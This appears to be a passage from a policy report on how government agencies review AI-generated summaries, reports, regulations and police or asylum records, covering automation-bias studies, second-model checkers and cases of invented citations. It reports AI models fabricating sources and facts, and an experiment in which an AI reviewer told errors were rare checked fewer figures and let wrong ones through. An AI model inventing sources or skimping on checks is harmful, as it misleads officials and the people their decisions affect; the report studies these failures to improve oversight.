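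In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a more specific warning improved physicians' scores. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of those cases contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The two parts of the warning were tested together, so their effects can't be separated, but the traffic light at least directs attention to particular cases.

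A chatbot's writing style may also affect whether people catch its errors. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. On clear-cut questions, the workers followed 85% of correct answers and 59% of wrong ones. When the chatbot wrote in the formal, bureaucratic style of a health department, they followed 91% of correct answers but only 9% of wrong ones. That estimate is imprecise, and one study isn't enough to rely on, but an agency could easily test the idea by changing its model's instructions.

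Links to sources let a reviewer check a claim, but they also make the text look more reliable to someone who doesn't check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. But in the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on references only about 12% of the time even with ChatGPT, the system whose references they used most.

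Links seem more useful when checking is the task. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people assessed claims about data, and they seemed to rate the wrong claims as less accurate when those claims came with citations. It also helps if the display suggests when to click. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of showing the model's uncertainty led people to click links 20% of the time when the answer was wrong and 12% when it was right. Without that display, the rates did not differ significantly. An agency that adds page references to its summaries should therefore record whether reviewers open them.

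*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias as mixed. But reviewers with too little time miss errors even without any bias. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. If that average is five minutes, a reviewer finds 18% of errors in one minute, 63% in five, and 95% in fifteen. Real reviewers won't follow this curve exactly, but training on automation bias won't enable them to search sixty pages in a minute.

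### Missing facts and rare errors

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements because there is no statement to trace to its source. To notice that a summary lacks a deadline, a caseworker has to know that the file contains one or that files of this kind usually do.

In the study of patient messages, physicians caught omissions and false statements at about the same low rate, although omissions would seem easier to miss. One possible explanation is that they judged most drafts without consulting the record, which would make an invented fact as hard to detect as a missing one. If so, reviewers who trace sentences to their sources should catch more of the inventions but no more of the omissions. To find omissions, they would have to list the file's main facts first and then look for each one in the summary.

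Reviewers also become less watchful when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed more than half of the targets in a condition where only 10% of items were targets. Accurate software can have a similar effect. In the visual search experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people accepted more of a mock AI system's false detections as the system became more accurate.

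This is partly habit and partly a sensible way to save effort. After 200 correct summaries, opening the next file feels like a waste of time, and usually it is. Lijo tested the effort-saving part on an AI reviewer, for which boredom is presumably not a factor. Each brief had nine figures to check. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures. After its review, 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate. Human reviewers may respond differently, but an agency that tells staff its tool is "99% accurate" gives them a reason not to check.

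A more accurate tool can reduce the number of errors that get through review even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose the share of an office's drafts with a consequential error falls from 10% to 2%, and its reviewers relax and catch 30% of those errors instead of 60%. Out of 1,000 drafts, the number with an error that gets through drops from 40 to 14. This is a smaller improvement than the fivefold drop in the error rate that the vendor would report.

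Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the number of missed errors. In the study with 10% targets, pooling several people's judgments did not reduce the misses. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote will usually miss it too. An agency that uses two reviewers should stop a draft when either one objects.

### The dispute over staffing

Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, proposed limited privileges and continuous monitoring instead. Will reports that Rojas would also require a strong risk management framework and an analysis of the agency's networks. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans involved. He compared AI to a gun given to a child and said "you are still responsible for the consequences".

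Both were talking mainly about agents and network security, but the same dispute arises over documents. Rojas is right about capacity. Comparing 40,000 summaries a year with their files, at half an hour each, would take a benefits office 20,000 hours, or about eleven full-time staff. Approving them at two minutes each would take 1,333 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. An office that can't hire eleven people will be tempted to approve the summaries quickly and report that a human reviews everything, which would create the false security Green warned about.

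Limiting an agent's privileges is a good substitute for review when the danger is what the agent might do, since an agent that can't close claims won't close one by mistake. But an official who reads a faulty summary can still close the claim. Phogat is also right about responsibility, but making an official responsible for an error doesn't help them find it.

The office could instead review fewer summaries properly. If it would refuse 8,000 of the 40,000 claims, comparing only those summaries with their files would cut the work to 4,000 hours, enough for a little over two people. Reviewers would then focus on the claims where an omission could deprive someone of a benefit, much like Veterans Affairs Canada's rule for its Claim Summary Tool. The office would still need to check some of the approved claims.

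### Checking with a second model

An agency can also have another AI model compare each draft with its source. This costs little and avoids reviewer fatigue, but it misses some kinds of error. Fox and colleagues tested this approach on clinical notes like those an AI scribe writes. They made a flawed copy of each accurate note by removing, adding or changing one fact. Then they had a model score both versions against the appointment transcript, using eight different designs for the check.

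The model scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or changed content, depending on the design, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%. Asking the model whether anything important was missing didn't help much. The researchers think this is because such an open question gives it nothing concrete to check.

The check improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of complete ones. If 60 of a hospital's 1,000 notes omitted something important, the checker would flag about 22 of them and miss the other 38, and it would also flag about 58 notes that were fine. Another version, with separate steps for listing and checking, raised fewer false alarms but found only 25% of the flawed notes. Both did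 poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing somewhere else. Fox's company, Composo, runs automated checkers of this kind, so it has an interest in the remedy, though the results reported here are modest.

A list-based checker also isn't designed to detect invented facts. In a small test with ten invented facts, one version usually scored the note with the invented fact higher than the accurate note, perhaps because it gave higher scores to notes that contained more. An agency would need separate checks for missing facts and false ones.

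Using a different company's model doesn't remove the weakness. When Fox and colleagues repeated two designs with a Google model instead of an OpenAI one, it detected false content in about 95% of pairs but omissions in only 55% to 68%. Two checks help much less when they miss the same errors. Suppose an official catches 30% of omissions and a model catches 37%. If their misses are unrelated, 44% of omissions get past both. If the model catches everything the official would have caught, 63% get past both, the same as with the model alone.

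A model can also copy the person it is supposed to check. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list of diagnoses was meant to be independent. But when clinicians gave their opinion first, the list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A checking model should therefore list the facts from the source before it sees the draft or anyone's conclusion.

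The wording of the instruction matters even more. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study to Fox and colleagues' paper, had AI models review possible errors in notes from three commercial scribes. Given the same evidence, the models confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another. An agency that reports an error rate from an automated check should publish the instruction with it and have people verify a sample of the results.

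Automated checks are more useful for narrow questions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors when it could search for sources. But its overall score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55%, implying that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. A law clerk can probably accept that many false alarms, because looking up a flagged case takes a few minutes and missing an invented one could embarrass the court.

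### When human review counts as verification

Reviewers can establish that a text is correct only if they have the sources and open them. The office also has to allow enough time, based on how long a careful comparison takes in a trial rather than on how many files it wants to finish. If the comparison takes half an hour in the trial but the logs show staff spending two minutes on each draft, they are approving drafts without checking them carefully.

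Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft without asking permission or falling behind on a target. An agency can check its records to see whether they use it. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and an official has approved 200 in a row, there is less than a 2% chance that all 200 were correct. One such run might be chance, but if most of the office has never rejected anything, either the staff aren't checking the drafts or they don't think they are allowed to reject them.

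The reviewer should record a reason that someone else can test, such as "deadline of 14 March confirmed on page 41", and not just tick "reviewed". This matters particularly in federal hiring, where, under OPM's advice, documented independent review can keep a tool out of the high-impact category. But even a good written reason doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed.

An agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in the queue, counting how many they find, and correcting the rest before the drafts reach anyone. If it plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 67% and 89%. Staff should know that the agency does this but not which drafts it has altered. The planted errors should be about as rare and as subtle as real ones, since frequent, obvious errors would make reviewers seem more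 alert than they usually are.

The agency should count omissions and false statements separately, and it should plant omissions carefully. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Someone therefore has to confirm that the deadline is gone from the summary before blaming a reviewer for not noticing the omission. The agency can then run the same altered drafts through its automated checker to find out which errors both the reviewers and the checker miss.

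## Official reports and rules with invented sources

A report on why children fall ill, or a plan for closing schools, doesn't decide any individual's case. Such documents usually fall outside the American high-impact category, because officials make the decisions later and can argue that the AI's output was not a principal basis for them. But these documents can shape policy for millions of people for years, and none of those people gets a decision letter that would give them a reason to check the footnotes.

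Since early 2025, outsiders have found invented sources in at least six official documents.

| Document and purpose | Inventions | Who found them | AI use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on the causes of childhood illness | 7 of 522 sources | Reporters | Not disclosed; outsiders inferred it | The administration replaced the sources and kept the findings |
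| Deloitte's review of Australia's system for penalising welfare recipients | Books, an article and a quotation from a judge | A welfare academic | Deloitte admitted it after press questions | Corrected report and partial refund |
| Education Accord, a ten-year plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 15 of 450 sources | Reporters | One minister denied it; the next government conceded it | The province took the report down and hired a firm to check every reference |
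| Deloitte's health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 sources | Reporters | Deloitte admitted it after exposure | Corrected citations and new provincial rules on disclosing AI |
| Proposal to close schools in Tromsø, Norway | 7 sources | University staff | The municipality admitted it after exposure | Withdrawn; two senior officials left, amid a separate purchasing scandal |
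| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least 10% of academic references | Reporters | The minister called it the most plausible explanation | Withdrawn |

### How the inventions got in

Tromsø's case is the best documented, because the municipality hired the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) explains that staff had ChatGPT summarise a text they had prepared about school sizes, then asked it for sources. Seven of the works it named didn't exist. Authors normally read a study before writing a sentence based on it, but here staff asked for sources after the text was written, and their request didn't limit ChatGPT to studies that anyone had read.

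Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department in a letter that Deloitte staff had entered the source list and draft citations into AI tools and asked for completed citations in a standard style. Completing a citation is more than clerical formatting because the AI has to supply any missing details, and a guessed title looks just as tidy as a real one.

Staff also had AI shorten a summary of a court case. The published summary contained errors, and the report included an invented quotation from the judge. Rudge, the academic who spotted the problems, considered this worse than the false references because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department followed the law (Associated Press, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, AM 920 The Answer).

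It is less clear whether AI produced the false citations in the Education Accord. The report cites a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, that doesn't exist. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) reports that the University of Victoria's style guide uses it as a made-up example of how to cite a film. A model may have reproduced the example, but a person could also have copied it and forgotten to replace it. According to the radio station VOCM, the education minister at the time was adamant that nobody had used AI to create the report. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the next government blamed AI for the false citations.

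Invented sources can also hide the fact that nobody has done the research. The health staffing plan cites a study to support its claim that recruitment and retention incentives save money in the long run. Martha MacLeod, supposedly one of the study's authors, told The Independent (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*) that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Looking for the study would have shown the plan's writers that they needed other evidence or a weaker claim.

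### What each check costs

A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but be misdescribed or irrelevant. The examples in the table come from the MAHA report, as described in NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. The times are rough assumptions.

| Problem | Example | Check | Time per citation | Time for 522 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent | A study of drug advertising and ADHD that the named journal never published | Look up the exact title, authors and journal issue | 3 minutes | 26 hours |
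| Misdescribed | A review of antidepressants cited as evidence that therapy works at least as well, though it didn't cover therapy | Open the source and find the passage that supports the claim | 15 minutes | 131 hours |
| Irrelevant | A study of college students cited on children's sleep | Have someone who knows the field judge whether it supports the claim | 30 minutes | 261 hours |

These assumptions roughly match what the reporters managed. They spent five days on the 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. If the two reporters named on the story both worked eight-hour days, together they spent about nine minutes on each citation. They found the seven nonexistent sources, dozens of smaller errors such as broken links, and several misdescribed studies.

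The easiest check of the Tromsø school report would have been to look up its 18 references, which would have taken 54 minutes at three minutes each. Reporters at the local newspaper iTromsø ran the report through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it attributed 9 of the references to AI (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026, *Skolen min*). Looking up references is also more useful than running a detector, because a reference written by AI can be correct and people sometimes invent references too.

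PwC found that the municipality also had a warning, because someone had asked in a comment on the draft whether AI had generated the sources. The working group started to check the reference list but didn't finish, partly because it lost two days when the deadline moved. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday for a presentation the following Monday, and no single person was responsible for the final check.

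A checker has to look for the exact study cited, because many of the invented studies carry the names of real researchers who work on the subject, and a quick search for the author will seem to confirm them. Links can mislead as well. The health staffing plan cites an article on stress among respiratory therapists, with a link that opens a page on the right journal's website, but the page is about something else. A program that only tests whether links work would have passed this citation.

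A source that doesn't turn up in a search may still exist, especially if it is an old or obscure report, so the NOTUS reporters wrote to the supposed authors, and the iTromsø reporters searched library and research databases and phoned the researchers. An email to an author takes a few minutes and can also show that a report misdescribes a source, which is how NOTUS learned that the antidepressant review had left out therapy.

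Looking up titles would have caught most of the inventions in all six documents. It would have missed the invented quotation attributed to the judge, because the court case is real. It would also have missed an error in the MAHA report, which gives an 800% increase in antipsychotic prescriptions for children from 1993 to 2009. The study it cites found an eightfold increase, which normally means 700%, from 1995 to 2005. The newspaper iTromsø reported about 100 arithmetic errors in the Tromsø school documents and several pages copied from older research. A lookup would not have revealed these problems either.

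One of the false references in the Australian report cited a real article by Terry Carney, with the correct journal and issue but the wrong title. According to the journalist's enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte had used the article to justify principles for designing modular software, whereas Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. A lookup would have exposed the wrong title, but a hurried editor would have corrected only that, making the bad citation look more credible.

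An agency can therefore look up every source and limit the slower checks to the citations behind its main findings and recommendations. If 60 of 522 citations support the recommendations, opening those 60 sources takes 15 hours. Looking up all 522 takes 26 hours, so the total is about a week's work for one person, on a report that may have taken months.

### Whether the findings survive

Almost everyone responsible for these documents has argued that the false citations didn't affect the findings. A spokesperson for the US health department told NOTUS that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". Deloitte made the same argument in Australia and Canada. Newfoundland's minister pointed out that only about 3% of the Education Accord's sources were false.

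That percentage is not enough to judge the plan. The plan may be fine if the 15 false sources support background remarks, but even one could undermine a recommendation if it is the only evidence for it. Somebody has to delete each false source and check what still supports the sentence. Replacing it with a real study on the same subject skips this step, and the new study may not support the claim either. NOTUS reported that the updated MAHA report contained new errors.

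PwC made the most careful case that invented sources had not affected a report's findings. It concluded that they had not influenced Tromsø's proposal to close eight schools, because the council had already voted in 2021 for fewer and larger schools. That vote explains why the municipality wanted to close schools, but not why it chose those eight. After a long dispute over access, iTromsø obtained hundreds of pages of chat logs and reported that staff had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. According to Giske and colleagues, the logs also showed the project leader telling ChatGPT not to check the quality of the text and sources. PwC may still be right that the invented sources had no influence, but AI contributed more than the citations.

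The defence is also odd, because if a report's conclusions stay the same when its evidence disappears, they probably didn't come from that evidence. Rudge said the Australian report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" and that its authors had cited the work without reading it.

### Drafts that officials sign

Agencies are now using AI for documents with more direct consequences. *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, to write reports to Congress. About 1.5 million Pentagon workers use the platform. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be "good enough".

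One can argue that these drafts are low-stakes because an official reads and signs them before they take effect. Officials often know the subject well, and their reading may be enough for a routine annual report that repeats figures they work with every day. Agency lawyers, the White House and the public also scrutinize regulations.

But South Africa's draft AI policy had Cabinet approval, which African News Agency (2026) dates to 25 March and 1 April. The government published the draft on 10 April and withdrew it on 26 April, after News24 reported that it cited fictitious sources. According to DLA Piper (2026), these made up at least 10% of the academic references. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes the minister, Solly Malatsi, as saying that AI-generated citations had probably been included "without proper verification". Nobody expects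 a Cabinet to check footnotes. Ministers assume that someone below them has done it, as Tromsø's managers did, and reviewers at every level tend to trust a polished draft.

Public consultation was better at catching false sources than the signatures were. University staff in Tromsø found the false sources while preparing their response to the proposal, and News24 found the ones in South Africa's draft while it was open for comment. In both cases the government withdrew the document before anyone had acted on it. This safeguard depends on outsiders having the reference list and the time to check it. Newfoundland's health staffing plan had been public for about six months before The Independent exposed its false citations.

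Reports to Congress may get no such scrutiny, because many never attract public attention and some are classified. They also draw largely on the Pentagon's own records, so looking up published sources won't help much. Omissions are probably the greater danger. If Congress asks for the cost, schedule and test results of a new ship and the generated report leaves out a failed test, the members who decide on next year's funding won't know anything is missing. The law that requires a report usually lists what it must cover. Staff can use that list as a checklist and find each item in the records before they read the draft.

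An error in a regulation is harder to undo than one in a report, because the regulation binds people until the agency amends it or a court strikes it down. American agencies must explain their reasoning and respond to significant public comments. If AI summarises 5,000 comments and leaves out the one that identifies a safety problem, the official who signs the rule may never learn of the problem, and a court could later set the rule aside because the agency ignored it.

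*The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), from the little-known accountability site Crosscheck, reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that don't exist. If that account is accurate, the department approved the policy without catching the problem, and a lawsuit exposed it.

### What US information quality rules already demand

OMB's M-25-21 leaves more general federal policies in force, so a report outside the high-impact category must still meet the government's rules on information quality. Congress passed the Information Quality Act in 2000, and OMB issued guidelines under it in 2002. Under these guidelines, agencies must review information before releasing it, make sure it is accurate, reliable and unbiased, and identify its sources as far as possible so that readers can judge them. People affected by an error can ask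 for a correction. OMB's 2004 peer review bulletin also generally requires agencies to have outside experts review influential scientific information before releasing it.

An invented citation clearly violates these rules, whether a person or a model invented it. The rules also cover a consultant's report if the agency publishes it as its own or appears to endorse it. They may not cover a report that goes only to Congress, since they concern information for the public.

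The guidelines are hard to enforce because a request for correction goes to the agency that made the mistake, and courts have generally refused to let people sue under the Act. They also leave each agency to design its own review, so an agency can review a report without anyone opening its sources. OMB could fix this with little effort by requiring a named official to confirm, before publication, that staff have looked up every source and read those behind the main findings.

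### What a contract with a consultancy can add

The Australian case shows why a contract should spell out duties on AI. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but not for citations. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that her department was "at no point" told that AI was responsible. She demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, citing the report's poor quality and Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI.

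A general duty to disclose AI use would not have been enough. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte admitted in the corrected report that it had used AI. But Deloitte's covering letter says the passage added to the report records AI use that the department had agreed to for the technical work. The letter does not mention the citations. A useful contract clause would require the consultancy to list every task it gave to AI, including editing and formatting, before the client accepts the report. Reviewers would then know which parts to check first.

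A warranty would do more than disclosure because it applies whatever caused the error. The consultancy could guarantee that every source exists, that a named member of its team has read the relevant passage, and that the passage supports the claim. It could also provide a file giving a page number and a copy or link for each source. Deloitte's Australian staff had all been trained to check AI output against sources, and the firm said they had reviewed the output. Deloitte (2025) later apologised for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". With a source file, the client could have seen the gaps without relying on the firm's account of its review.

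The contract also needs to provide a remedy, since there may be no other. In Newfoundland, a resident complained to the accounting regulator about the health staffing plan. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, reports that the regulator couldn't investigate because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and not Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm. The province has since changed its policy on disclosing AI in procurement. A contract could require free correction, repayment in proportion to the damage, and access to the relevant chat logs. Requiring access to the logs is realistic, since the state's representative in Tromsø's region ruled that such logs fall under Norway's freedom of information law.

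Clients should still do some checking before they pay. A small sample can easily miss invented sources. If a client had looked up 30 of the Education Accord's 450 sources at random, it would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 15 known to be false. The same size of sample from the MAHA report, which had seven known false sources out of 522, would have had a 34% chance. Looking up all 450 of the Accord's sources would take less than 23 hours at three minutes each. The client could do that itself and withhold the final instalment until it has found every source.

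## Generated text in police, immigration and social care files

Unlike public reports, police briefings, interview summaries and social work notes often have no references that readers can look up, and few people outside the agency see them. Colleagues may rely on such text months later without knowing that AI wrote it. The text is also hard to classify when it is generated, because nobody knows in March whether a note will become a principal basis for a decision in October.

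### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council considered whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police briefed the group on 7 October. The chair asked for a clearer rationale, and a senior officer replied by letter on 10 October. On 16 October the group advised barring the supporters. After public criticism, it met again on 24 October to reconsider, with a longer police paper.

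The paper stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that someone at the force traced the claim to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

The invented match can't explain the original ban, because the group first heard about the match eight days later. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of the UK Parliament, found that the letter of 10 October already contained material from an AI search. The letter described disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax, and claimed that "people were thrown into the river". By 24 October, the police paper blamed Maccabi supporters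 for throwing them in. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors about one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

AI did not cause all the errors. The paper also claimed that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police after turning them into an email, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's advice. Officers already believed that the supporters were unusually dangerous, so they had little reason to question claims that supported this belief.

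The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the paper never went through it. Looking up West Ham's past results would have shown in a minute or two that the match was invented.

Finding out where the claim came from took much longer. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, eighty days after the meeting. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, which staff had used without authorisation. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

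Guildford stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleged that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

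LBC reports that the force has also blocked all access to Copilot. But search engines now show AI-generated answers too, so staff can still copy an invented fact without opening a chatbot.

The force lacked traceability, the ability to tell which passages in a document were generated, from what source, and who checked them. A note beside the sentence, such as "Copilot answer, not yet checked", would have warned every officer who read it later.

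### Use-of-force reports written with ChatGPT

In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force in the Chicago area. In a footnote, she described body camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had given it only a brief sentence and several images.

Above the Law quotes the judge as writing in the footnote that "to the extent that agents use ChatGPT" for these reports, this undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy". She did not find that AI had produced any particular false statement. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force*, the judge found that video contradicted one agent's written claim that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile". Nothing in that account connects the agent's report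 to ChatGPT, and agents can also write inaccurate reports without AI.

A use-of-force report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why they responded as they did. If the agent supplies one sentence and some pictures, the model fills in the rest with whatever such reports usually contain. It might write that a protester "advanced aggressively" because that phrase is common in them. The agent may then sign the report because it sounds right, and a court may treat the wording as the agent's own recollection.

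To check the report, someone has to compare it with the video, and the agent has to say which details they remember. Published sources would be useless here. If the agent recorded what they remembered before using any AI, a supervisor could see what the model had added.

### Police report drafting tools

Tools built for police work have more information to work from. KVPR (2025), a California radio station, describes how police in Fresno use Draft One, Axon software that transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report from it. The officer then edits the draft as necessary and signs off on the final version.

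A draft generated from audio leaves out a lot. If a man silently drops a knife behind a car, the officer has to add that detail. If two people are shouting, the draft may attribute a threat to the wrong one. An officer who was there can probably correct both mistakes in a few minutes if they read the draft soon after the incident and it has not already begun to change their memory of what happened.

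Policing Insight reports that police chiefs whose officers used Draft One did not know which reports AI had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports they presented as their own. Without knowing this, a chief can't tell whether AI-drafted reports are more or less accurate than others, or whether the tool saves time. A fair test would assign incidents at random to be written up with or without the tool, log the officers' time, including any spent watching the footage, and have someone compare the signed reports with the footage.

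Draft One keeps no log of which words came from the officer and which from the software, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports. It also warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report can blame the AI and admit only to careless editing.

Utah and California have passed laws on generated text in police reports. Utah requires a disclaimer on reports that contain it, and officers must certify that they checked those reports for accuracy, according to the EFF. California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. The table draws on accounts by Police1, Kiowa County Press and Policing Insight.

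| Question about the report | What California requires | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages did AI write? | A notice on every page, and the first AI draft kept for as long as the official report | Whether the officer left a passage unchanged because it was right or because they didn't read it |
| What was the source? | An audit trail that identifies the video and audio used | What the officer saw or heard that the camera missed |
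| Who checked it? | The name of the person who used the AI, and the officer's sign-off | Whether the officer compared the draft with the footage |

Keeping the first draft is the most useful of these duties. Suppose a report states that a driver smelled of alcohol. If the AI draft doesn't include that sentence, the officer added it and can be questioned about it. If the draft does include it, a defence lawyer can ask whether an officer said it aloud on the recording or the model invented it, since a microphone can't detect a smell. The law also prevents the AI draft from counting as the officer's official statement, so the officer has to adopt a version as their own.

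A notice on every page is much less useful by itself, because once most reports carry it, readers will probably pay it no more attention than other standard wording.

Two investigations in Derbyshire, England, show why a police force might need to trace generated text years later. In June 2026, Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that an officer had allegedly used AI to create evidential material in several cases. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) described an inquiry into a senior detective who had allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. The two reports may concern the same person. If the allegations are true, someone will have to review the cases and work out what AI contributed to each, which could take days if drafts were saved and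 may be impossible otherwise.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decision-makers who had the summaries with others who didn't. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

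Technical specialists reviewed each summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation found that the tool had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. This is encouraging for the summaries that passed review, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if officials also received the faulty ones. If the Home Office summarised 10,000 interviews a year without this review and the rate held, about 900 applicants would have a summary with an error or a gap.

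The 23-minute saving also covers only the decision-makers' time. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to check each summary, the net saving is three minutes.

The specialists may have missed some errors too. Byline Times (2025) cites a report in which half of the pilot's caseworkers complained that the tool gave them wrong information. In the Home Office's own survey, about six of the 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Decision-makers who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it, because the designers had left out source references to keep the pilot simple. Some users said they saved little time because of this. Veterans Affairs Canada's summaries link to the original documents, which makes statements much easier to check.

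An interview summary can contain errors made before the AI was used. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points to the added risk in summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English. If an interpreter turns "they came for me twice" into "they came for me", a faithful summary will repeat the mistake. The transcript will contain the same mistake, so a checker would have to listen to the recording or ask the applicant to find it.

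The Home Office has not explained publicly how it would keep faulty summaries from reaching officials if the summary tool were used more widely. Asked about this in Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), cited the "Human in the Loop" principle in *Asylum* and said the tool could not decide a claim. In the pilot, though, specialists kept faulty summaries from officials by reviewing them, and a decision-maker who doesn't reread the transcript can't replace that review. Another 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, states that the department had not yet used the summary tool operationally. A second tool, which searches and summarises information about applicants' countries, is already available to all asylum decision-makers, according to Open Rights Group.

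### Transcription in social work

Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI to transcribe and summarise their conversations with the people they help. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). Many said the tools saved time. In *Scribe and prejudice*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) writes that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people.

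Some of the errors were serious. CARE (2026), a charity, reports that the research found "gibberish" in transcripts and false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records, and that 85 local authorities use such tools. Interviews like these can show that false entries happen, but not how often. Councils could measure how often they happen, but Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that councils' own evaluations mostly look at efficiency.

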